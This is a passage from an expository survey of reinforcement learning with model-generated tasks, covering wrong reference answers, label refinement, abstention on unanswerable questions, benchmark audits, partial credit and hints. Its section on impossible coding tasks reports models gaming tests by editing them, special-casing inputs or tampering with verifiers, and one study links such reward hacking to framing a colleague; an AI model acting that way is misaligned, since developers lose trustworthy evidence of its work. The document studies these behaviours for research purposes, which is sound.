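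A generator and solver that share weights are an extreme case. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both roles, 33% of the majority labels were correct in the third round, compared with 49% for separate models. They suspect that a model becomes overconfident about questions it has written.

Rewarding agreement can make this worse, since a solver can earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, as happened in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs. Yet when solvers agree on an answer that differs from the reference, their agreement can be useful evidence that the question or its reference answer is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options. All 37 failed the same 160 questions, and the reference answer was correct for most of them. But on seven questions, at least 36 models chose the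 same "wrong" answer, and in six of those, the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

This suggests a way to separate task A, the hard contest problem, from task B, the same problem with a wrong reference answer. Solvers that can't do a problem tend to give different wrong answers, whereas solvers that can do it will agree with each other and not with a wrong reference. Online Label Refinement, a method for correcting reference answers during training, also relies on majority answers. However, the evidence from seven questions is thin, and on one of them nearly every model really did make the same mistake. Task B as described would have no majority to detect, because a solver gets the right answer 2% of the time.

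### What demanding agreement discards

Keeping a task only if every attempt matches the reference answer would discard nearly all tasks of medium difficulty. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing, and one it gets right half the time has a 0.4% chance. With GRPO, the tasks that pass would also produce no update. Requiring full agreement makes sense only when the checkers are stronger than the solver in training. PROPEL uses a milder version of this rule, requiring a task to score well with two probes.

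*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict filter to train models to call software tools. Its generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call. The solver makes several attempts at each task, and the system keeps tasks on which the attempts consistently agree with the generator's call. It sorts the tasks it keeps into easy, medium and hard, and trains on a mixture. The reference answer and the attempts come from separately trained models, so agreement is stronger evidence here than in R-Zero, where the solver agrees only with itself. But both models start from the same base model, so they may still share errors.

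The generator earns the maximum difficulty reward when two to six of the solver's eight attempts match its tool call. One match earns 0.58. No match earns 0, because Acikgoz and colleagues consider tasks with no matches likely to be ambiguous, badly posed or unsolvable. Like Absolute Zero's rule, this also removes the reward for valid tasks that the solver can't yet do. A separate check rewards the generator if the values in its tool call appear word for word in the request. In a tool-calling version of the pencil problem, that check would detect the missing number of pencils per box without any attempts by the solver.

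Tool-R0 raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8. When the two roles shared weights, the score was only 30.4. The main ablations tested the rewards and the use of separate models, so it is unclear how much the agreement filter contributed.

### When people disagree

Human annotators provide evidence that does not come from another language model. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) studied SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which annotators decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence is "A man holds a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A musician is performing", some people might choose "implies" and others "neither". A two–two split among four annotators has an entropy of 1 bit, and a three–one split has 0.81 bits.

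Researchers trained three small language models on SNLI and tracked how they learned 3,647 of its sentence pairs. Where annotators disagreed more, the models were less confident in the stored label, made more errors and had higher losses. Sentence length, rare words and other surface features predicted almost none of the differences in human disagreement or model performance. So a short, simple sentence pair can still be hard to learn because people disagree on its label.

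Part of this link is automatic, because when annotators split evenly, the stored label is close to arbitrary and any model will often fail to match it. This makes the measure useful for screening tasks. If both the solvers and the annotators split on a pair, the solvers may learn little from more training beyond one annotator's preference. If the solvers split but the annotators agree, the pair is a better candidate for training.

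Annotators can also disagree because a sentence is hard to read or one of them made a mistake. Collecting several labels for each item is expensive. In advanced mathematics, few people could label the tasks, and if they disagreed, it would more likely be because some had made an error than because the problem had two right answers.

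## What wrong answers and unanswerable tasks do in training

No filter catches every bad task, so some wrong reference answers and unanswerable questions reach the solver and can harm its training. When Li and colleagues repaired the invalid questions in a training set, the solver's final average rose by more than three points. The damage from a wrong reference answer depends largely on whether the solver ever gives that answer itself.

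### Two kinds of wrong label

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls a wrong label active if the solver sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. If the stored answer is 9,731, all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the attempts are wasted. If the stored answer is 14, which results from a common slip, the solver might answer 14 three times, 12 four times and 10 once. GRPO then gives each answer of 14 an advantage of +1.29 and every other answer −0.77, including the four correct ones.

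The paper separates inactive from active labels at a probability of zero, but a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. In practice, the boundary depends on the number of attempts. Even a wrong answer with a probability of 1% will sometimes turn up in a group of eight and earn a large advantage, so an inactive label can later become active.

The researchers compared the two kinds of wrong label by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems. Inactive labels replaced correct answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, while active labels replaced them with wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, with and without a correction method called Online Label Refinement (OLR). Before this training, the model scored 24.8.

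| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with OLR | Active | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 90% inactive labels, the 80 correctly labelled problems still raised the score by 11 points, but with 90% active labels, the model ended up worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, the two kinds of label led to similar mathematics scores, but active labels did more harm in other subjects. At 50%, the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge was 57.2 with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones.

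### Online Label Refinement

OLR relies on the solver improving about as much on wrongly labelled problems as on correctly labelled ones early in training. This happens because what the solver learns from correct labels carries over to the other problems. With half the labels wrong, the solver's majority answer became correct on more than 60% of the problems in both groups before progress levelled off.

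After about five passes through the data, OLR starts to replace stored answers with majority answers. It does so only if the majority answer meets two criteria:

- **Rising share.** OLR records what share of the attempts gave the majority answer in each pass and fits a line through these shares. The line must rise by more than 0.05 per pass.
- **Stability.** The current majority answer must also be the one that has held the majority most often so far.

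If the majority answer appears in 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of eight attempts over five passes, the slope is about 0.09, which is above the required 0.05. If it appears in 7 or 8 attempts every time, the slope cannot reach 0.05. OLR therefore keeps the stored answer, even a wrong one, on problems where the solver was consistent from the start.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the correct answer pulls ahead of an active wrong label. The correct answer must start out more likely than the wrong one. Training on correctly labelled problems must also, on average, make correct answers more likely on the wrongly labelled ones, with a strength of at least γ. Finally, the share of wrong labels must be below

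ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. If these are equal and γ is 0.25, the limit is 20%. If γ is 1, it is 50%. With enough attempts per problem, the correct answer's lead then grows steadily during early training. Above the limit, a companion theorem predicts that the wrong answers take over.

The condition on γ concerns an average, so it does not guarantee the conclusion for each problem. Carry-over may be absent where the solver needs it most, for example on Chen and colleagues' "unlearnable" problems, whose gradients had little in common with those of any other problems.

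Across the five noise levels, OLR raised the mathematics average by a mean of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. With half the labels wrong, more than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct, and dropping either criterion lowered this figure by about 20 points. OLR also beat a method that ignored the stored labels and trained only on majority answers, which scored 36.9.

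The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends heavily on the slope threshold. With 50% active labels, the score was 35.5 without OLR, 41.9 with a threshold of 0.05, 35.4 with 0.025 and 36.8 with 0.075, a peak sharp enough that it could be partly luck. Inactive labels gave steadier results, scoring 40.2, 44.9 and 39.4 at the same three thresholds and 36.1 without OLR. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains in mathematics were only 1.2 points with active labels and 0.3 with inactive ones.

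### When the rising majority is wrong

The paper also proves that a replacement label is very likely to be correct, but the proof assumes that the solver's most likely answer is the correct one. If a particular mistake is more likely, extra attempts make that mistake more likely to win the vote. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, and on 73% of those in the 2024 AIME.

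Training itself can also produce a rising majority. If the stored answer is an active wrong label, the model is rewarded each time it gives that answer, so the answer's share rises and it may become the majority. OLR then replaces the label with the same wrong answer. OLR can also overwrite a correct label with a wrong answer whose share is rising.

In one run in the synthesis that trained only on majority answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model the same way. It improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. An answer that a model is converging on in this way would meet both of OLR's criteria.

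Wrong majority labels do less harm when the solver's mistakes are scattered. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case where only 37% of the majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. If two of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other six are wrong in different ways, the wrong answer wins the vote, but those six attempts are still correctly marked wrong.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

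Several studies in 2025 suggested that wrong rewards hardly matter. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In another study, a related model still reached 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips.

Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse, and the original model's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was released after the model. One proposed explanation is that the algorithm's limit on the size of updates amplifies useful habits the model already has. Another is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers have not settled which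 explanation is right.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a related claim, that training on entirely wrong labels works nearly as well as training on correct ones. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong, but eight in a sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and only one recorded, and in other cases the checker did not match a correct answer because it was in a different format.

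They then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem and used a program and a GPT-5 judge to compare the supposedly wrong labels with these lists. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Compared with training on correct labels, training on only wrong ones lowered the same model's score by 9 points on MATH-500, 10 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

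These labels were necessarily active because they were the model's own mistakes. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". With one attempt per problem, the trained model still solved more problems than the untrained one, but with several attempts it solved fewer.

Random labels did even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is surprising, because a random number should usually be an inactive label. A likely reason is that the training set contained no correct labels to outweigh chance matches. When just one of 16 attempts at a problem matches the label by chance, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, so nearly all the updates rewarded chance matches.

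Zhu and Kang also studied human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Training on the originals led to 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on test questions that other researchers had corrected.

A month later, Rahman and colleagues reported that models could sometimes tolerate many more wrong labels. They replaced correct labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer, so their labels were active too. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse results once half the labels were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same at every noise level, which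 suggests that the model memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones.

The studies partly disagree because they measured different things. Zhu and Kang compared noisy training with clean training, while Rahman and colleagues mainly asked whether a model still improved. The OLR experiment is consistent with both sets of results. With 70% active labels and no correction, its model scored 35.0, 10 points above the untrained model but 3 below the run with 10% active labels.

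The experiments also differed in their supply of good problems. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts, so every correct label was likely to produce an update. With 70% of 2,048 labels wrong, more than 600 correct ones remained. That was more than enough for the Qwen models, which improved about as much from eight correctly labelled problems as from 2,048 in the same study. Zhu and Kang's main experiment had no correct labels.

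The type of noise also matters. If each mark flips at random with probability f, a correct answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong answer earns f. When f is 40%, correct answers still earn 0.2 more, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At 50%, the difference disappears. If the stored answer is instead the solver's most common mistake, the correct answer always earns nothing, and more attempts at that problem cannot help. In Zhu and Kang's tests, algorithms that correct for random noise failed on such labels, even when given the true error rate.

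The model's earlier training explains some of the rest. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The model could then improve even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Training on the worked solutions without the extra mathematics was not enough to produce this result.

Verifier errors that a solver can trigger on any task are more dangerous than wrong answers to individual problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier altered to accept any attempt containing the word "python". Training against it cut the solver's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. When the trigger worked only half the time, the solver did not learn to exploit it.

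### Questions that lack information

If a question has no answer, any reference answer is wrong. Ordinary RLVR also doesn't reward the solver for pointing this out. "I don't know" always earns 0, while a guess sometimes earns 1, so guessing is never worse.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement finetuning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Refusals fell for all four models. On word problems with missing or faulty information, one Qwen model refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

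To reverse this, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to make solvable problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or replacing a number with a vague phrase. They replaced 10% of the training set with these problems and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table shows how often each trained model correctly refused.

| Solver | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
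|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model needed a 30% share to reach about 90%. Shi and colleagues take the factual results as a sign that models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But their five test sets of answerable questions were all mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse most factual questions would score just as well.

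Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by up to 5 points, and by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. Part of the cost may come from an incentive to refuse hard problems, which R-Quest's reward for rejecting questions also creates. Suppose a share u of the training questions is unanswerable, the solver cannot tell them from the rest, and it solves an answerable one with probability p. Refusing then pays more when

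p < u / (1 − u)

When 10% of the questions are unanswerable, this limit is 11%, so the solver does better by refusing problems like task A, which it gets right 2% of the time. When 50% are unanswerable, the limit is 100%. In the experiment, raising the share of unanswerable questions from zero to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

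Wrong labels occur here too. Two of the researchers checked samples of o3-mini's work and found that only 87% of its supposedly unanswerable questions were really unanswerable. Training on the other 13% rewards the solver for answering "I don't know", which any solver can do, when it could have solved the problem.

Models often notice that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs of this recognition in the reasoning of models that then failed to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models abstain less well than ordinary instruction-following models. The reasoning models often noticed early that information was missing but still wrote at least as much as they did on answerable questions, so the remedy was to reward shorter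 reasoning. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) instead trains the model to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it.

Other methods reward more than a refusal. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for naming what is missing. Its 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking for the missing fact first, giving a conditional answer second and abstaining third. For task E, the pencil problem, a conditional answer would be 6n − 10, where n is the number of pencils per box. *TIAR* (2026) reports that abstention training narrowed the gap separating 8-billion-parameter models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

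A generator designed to delete the number of pencils can store "cannot be answered" as the reference answer, which makes task E valid. The harm comes from incomplete questions that the generator treats as complete.

### Impossible coding tasks

In programming, a solver can sometimes earn the reward on a task that has no legitimate solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the description. A "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example from 2 to 3, while a "conflicting" version requires two different results for the same input. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, so any pass counts as cheating.

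GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software-repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of one-off tasks that required a single function. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test input and returned the expected result, or counted calls so that the same input could give two answers. Telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test, instead of fitting the code to it, reduced its cheating rate on conflicting single-function tasks from 92% to 1%.

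*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on impossible single-function tasks in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All the passes came from one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%, and every pass used a special case for the altered test. These models had tools, which GPT-5 did not have on its single-function tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with GPT-5's.

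These rates describe finished models. To test the effect of training on such tasks, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with wrong tests. In some runs the model learned to cheat, and its cheating rate reached about 100%. These models also behaved worse in unrelated tests, such as a scenario where an AI trading assistant could frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change.

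The instructions in these runs hinted at the available tricks, and every problem had faulty tests. The experiment therefore shows how far cheating can go under conditions that favour it, but not how often a few impossible tasks in a large pool would start it. *Checking the Checkers* describes solvers that tried to tamper with their verifier, failed, went back to honest work and later succeeded. They did so most readily when honest rewards were scarce, so scarcity seems to make cheating more likely.

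Teaching a model good behaviour first may not stop it from cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding environments that it could cheat, then tested it on held-out impossible tasks. Earlier training to give the model a good character did not prevent the cheating.

Cheating also distorts the signals used to choose tasks. If a solver passes an impossible task by special-casing in 43% of its attempts, the task gets a learnability score of 0.245, almost the maximum. Absolute Zero's reward would give the generator 0.875 for a task that the solver passed only by cheating, in one attempt out of eight. The check that removes non-deterministic programs would not catch such tasks, because their tests are deterministic.

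One remedy is to let the solver report a faulty task. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person, the cheating rate on conflicting repair tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. In training, flagging would need its own reward, which would again give the solver an incentive to give up on hard problems.

Another remedy is to find the contradiction before the solver sees the task. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates the description and the tests into Lean separately, so the tests cannot influence the reading of the description. It then looks for a proof that no program can satisfy both. As with other Lean filters, the translations can be wrong, and a "no conflict" verdict does not guarantee that a solution exists.

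## Sorting the tasks that no solver has solved

The tasks that a solver fails every time include the hard, valid ones that developers most want to find. Faulty tasks can easily outnumber them, because a single lucky success removes a hard task from the group, while most faulty tasks stay in it.

### Why faulty tasks pile up

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks. Of these, 200 are invalid, and the solver never passes them. It passes each of 100 hard tasks 5% of the time and each of 700 moderate ones half the time. After eight attempts at each task, about 100 × 0.95^8 = 66 hard tasks and 700 × 0.5^8 = 3 moderate ones are still unsolved. The unsolved group therefore contains about 269 tasks, 74% of them invalid.

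The table shows what eight more attempts would achieve. The stronger solver in the last column passes the hard tasks 30% of the time and the moderate ones 90% of the time.

| Tasks | Written | Unsolved after 8 attempts | After 8 more by the same solver | After 8 more by a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hard | 100 | 66 | 44 | 4 |
| Moderate | 700 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
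| Invalid share | 20% | 74% | 82% | 98% |

The original solver would need about 56 more attempts per task to match eight attempts by the stronger one. But the figures in the last column are correct only if the stronger solver has some chance of solving each hard task. If half of the hard tasks are beyond both solvers, 52 hard tasks remain unsolved and only 79% of the unsolved tasks are invalid. A developer who discarded all the unsolved tasks would then lose the hardest valid ones.

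The share of unsolved tasks that are invalid also depends on how many invalid tasks the generator writes. Li and colleagues found that about 60% of the tasks in R-Zero's fifth round were invalid. At that rate, if the other tasks keep the same proportions, 95% of the tasks that a solver fails eight times would be invalid.

### Audits of unsolved tasks

Real collections show the same pattern, even after careful screening. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software-repair tasks from Python projects, selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4%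 of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. In one task, a diagram tool had to display Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The other team checked only reported flaws, so it could catch false alarms but not missed flaws, and the true share may be higher. The audit also had no comparison group of tasks that o3 solved reliably. The SWE-Gym audit did have a comparison group, and it found faulty tests far more often in the never-solved tasks than in the sometimes-solved ones.

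A task can be faulty even if a stronger solver later solves it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that this parameter might have been added to the Django web framework around version 4.1, so the release notes were probably in its training data. A developer who used GPT-5.2 as the stronger solver would have moved these faulty tasks into the solved group.

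OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

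The best model had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, failing 144 tasks. The agents and researcher called 200 tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 of them. One reason is that some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. An audit of only the unsolved tasks would miss these.

Experts also make mistakes in subjects where few people could check their work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with a known answer. They at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. When they consulted the physicists who had written those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected answers matched the model's. With these corrections, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it had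 web access.

Differences between the model's answers and the stored answers prompted these checks, so an error that GPT-6 Astra shared with a physicist would not have prompted one. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues accepted the alternative conventions that the models had used.

None of the five agents solved the remaining problem, with or without web access. The solver is given a curve and has to find a differential equation that would produce it. The problem's writer started from the equation and so knew something the solver has to guess, and the intended solution also stretches the meaning of some terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from imprecise data. It has a known solution, but whether the question determines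 that solution is debatable, so if a filter had to label the problem valid or invalid, either label would be defensible.

A solver's judgment that a task is impossible is also unreliable. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra failed three more problems and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible.

Two models can also audit the tasks. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (Zhai and Chen, 2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 separately review 3,901 multiple-choice science questions from a training set to get clean data for testing a training method called Lookahead Self-Distillation. If the models chose the same option, it became the correct answer. If both rejected every option and derived the same answer, that answer replaced the text of the option marked correct. If they disagreed, the question was removed.

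This changed or removed 27% of the 720 physics questions. In some of them, a fragment of the question had become option A, and the answer key marked that fragment as correct. A solver that guesses among four options matches a wrong key a quarter of the time, but one that reliably finds the true answer fails every time. So a question with a wrong answer key looks harder as the solver improves.

Nine people with at least a bachelor's degree checked the result. They worked in three groups, which judged 100%, 99% and 99% of 100 randomly chosen answers correct. If the sample came from all the questions that were kept, only two or three of the 100 would be ones the models had changed, so the check barely tested those changes. It did not cover the 177 removed questions, which may include valid ones that were too hard for one of the models.

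### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

An audit can show that a task is faulty. To show that an unsolved task is learnable, a developer can help the solver until it starts to succeed, for example by rewarding progress on attempts that fail overall.

*RL Grokking Recipe* did this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of these in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training with pass-or-fail rewards made no progress.

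The reward from partial credit for each test passed levelled off after about 100 steps. At that point, fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. After the switch back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before it jumped. The trained model solved the 100 puzzles held back for testing, so it had learned a general method and not just the answers to its 742 training puzzles. A developer who gave up after 400 steps would have classified the whole family of puzzles as unlearnable.

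The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles. The partial reward rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. A task with one wrong test could produce the same pattern, because a solver can learn to pass all the other tests but never that one. So a plateau in partial reward is not enough to tell whether a test is wrong or the solver needs another kind of help.

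Software tests provide partial credit automatically, but most other tasks need another source of it. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses reference solutions to reward partial progress on hard problems. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the generator create intermediate goals along with the task. The generator first explores a simulated environment, such as a household where an agent might have to find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere else. It then states a task and carries it out, saving the final state of the environment as the reference. It can also save the state after each subtask.

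A solver that reaches the final state earns 1. Otherwise it earns the share of the K subtasks that it completed. If qⱼ is the probability that a failed attempt completes exactly j subtasks, and all G attempts in a group fail, they all earn the same reward with probability

q₀^G + q₁^G + … + q_K^G

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, which always happens with pass-or-fail rewards when every attempt fails. Rewarding completed subtasks can make this less likely. Suppose half of the failed attempts complete no subtasks, 30% complete one and 20% complete two. The probability that all eight attempts in a group earn the same reward is then only 0.4%. But if 95% complete none and 5% complete one, the probability is 66%, so subtasks help little when the solver can barely begin.

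The table gives success rates on three benchmarks for different versions of the system. The generator in the first row writes tasks without acting in the environment, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts serves as the reference.

| Version | Household tasks | Science experiments | Everyday apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only writes tasks | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Generator carries out its tasks | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
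| Generator also records subtasks | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

With subtask rewards, 22% of attempts earned nothing by the end of training on the everyday apps, compared with 39% without them. Most of the benefit came on complex tasks. However, the version with subtasks also rewarded the generator for including them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partial credit on the solver.

The generator's run proves that the final state is reachable, which rules out many impossible tasks. But the solver sees only the written description. Liu and colleagues check that every object or app named in the description appeared in the generator's run, but they don't check that the description mentions everything the final state requires. If the generator put a cup on a shelf and closed a cupboard, but the description mentioned only the cup, a solver that followed it could fail and still earn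 partial credit.

### Hints from a known solution

A hint lets the solver start partway through a problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They gave the model the opening of a known solution and told it to continue. For each problem, they tried several openings and used the shortest that led to at least one success. If none did, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of original and hinted problems.

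The table shows results on these hard problems.

| Training | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| The same mixture, with hints added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

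Even the untrained model solved a few of these problems when it tried again, so 128 failures had not meant a pass rate of exactly zero. Ordinary training on the hard problems, without any hints, produced much of the improvement because it could build on occasional successes. Hints helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems.

These results come from the problems used in training, so some of the gain could be memorisation. Accuracy in one attempt also rose on a separate competition, HMMT 2025, from 29.1% before training to 31.0% after training on the hard problems alone and 37.8% after training with hints.

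A model that solves a problem with a hint may still fail without it. In another experiment, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. They think restating the hint had helped the model learn to reach similar steps by itself.

Hints can also make a faulty task look sound. In task E, the pencil problem with a missing number, the generator's solution might begin "Six boxes of twelve hold 72 pencils." A solver that continues from there will answer 62 and pass. The opening of a wrong solution to task B, the contest problem with a wrong reference answer, could likewise lead the solver to that answer. A hinted success therefore shows only that the solver can get from the hint to the stored answer. It is better evidence that the task is valid if someone has independently checked the solution the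 hint came from.

For task D, inverting SHA-256, the generator could reveal all but the last eight bits of a 256-bit input. The solver could then try the 256 possibilities, but this would not help it find the input without the hint. When a solver succeeds only if given a nearly complete solution, we can infer little from its success about whether the original task is learnable.

Failure with a hint is also ambiguous. Qu and colleagues note that the opening of a solution may not be enough if the model lacks knowledge the problem requires. The solution might also be wrong, or the opening might stop before the difficult step.

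### Easier tasks that teach the missing skill

The easy problems in that experiment slowed progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of training to keep improving on problems that already earn reward. Yet Prakash and Buvanesh found that adding easier tasks was the only thing that worked. The results are compatible because the two experiments used different kinds of easy task.

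In Prakash and Buvanesh's hard puzzles, ten branches of ten steps each extend from a central point, and the model must find the path to the end of one branch. Adding puzzles with five branches of five steps allowed the model to learn the hard ones. A model trained only on the smaller puzzles solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Two other sets of easier puzzles did not help, and in both cases the model learned only the easy half of the training set. When the easier puzzles had two branches of five steps, it learned to explore two branches and then answer. With five branches of two steps, it learned to look up the answer directly, without the backtracking that longer paths require.

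The denser rewards in this study failed because they scored each step by whether further attempts from that point succeeded, and none did. The tests in *RL Grokking Recipe* and the saved states in Explorer-Zero measure progress directly, so an attempt can earn a reward even if the solver never finishes the task.

*RL Grokking Recipe* also compared two sets of preparatory puzzles of similar difficulty. The model mastered the family of puzzles about colour sequences after practising on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits and compared the resulting numbers. The preparatory tasks had to teach a relevant skill as well as being easier.

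When practice on easier tasks leads to success on a hard one, and that success carries over to new examples, the hard task was learnable. A failure could just mean that the developer chose the wrong practice. For example, a developer who had tried only Prakash and Buvanesh's four training algorithms and the two unhelpful sets of puzzles would have concluded that the ten-by-ten puzzles were unlearnable.

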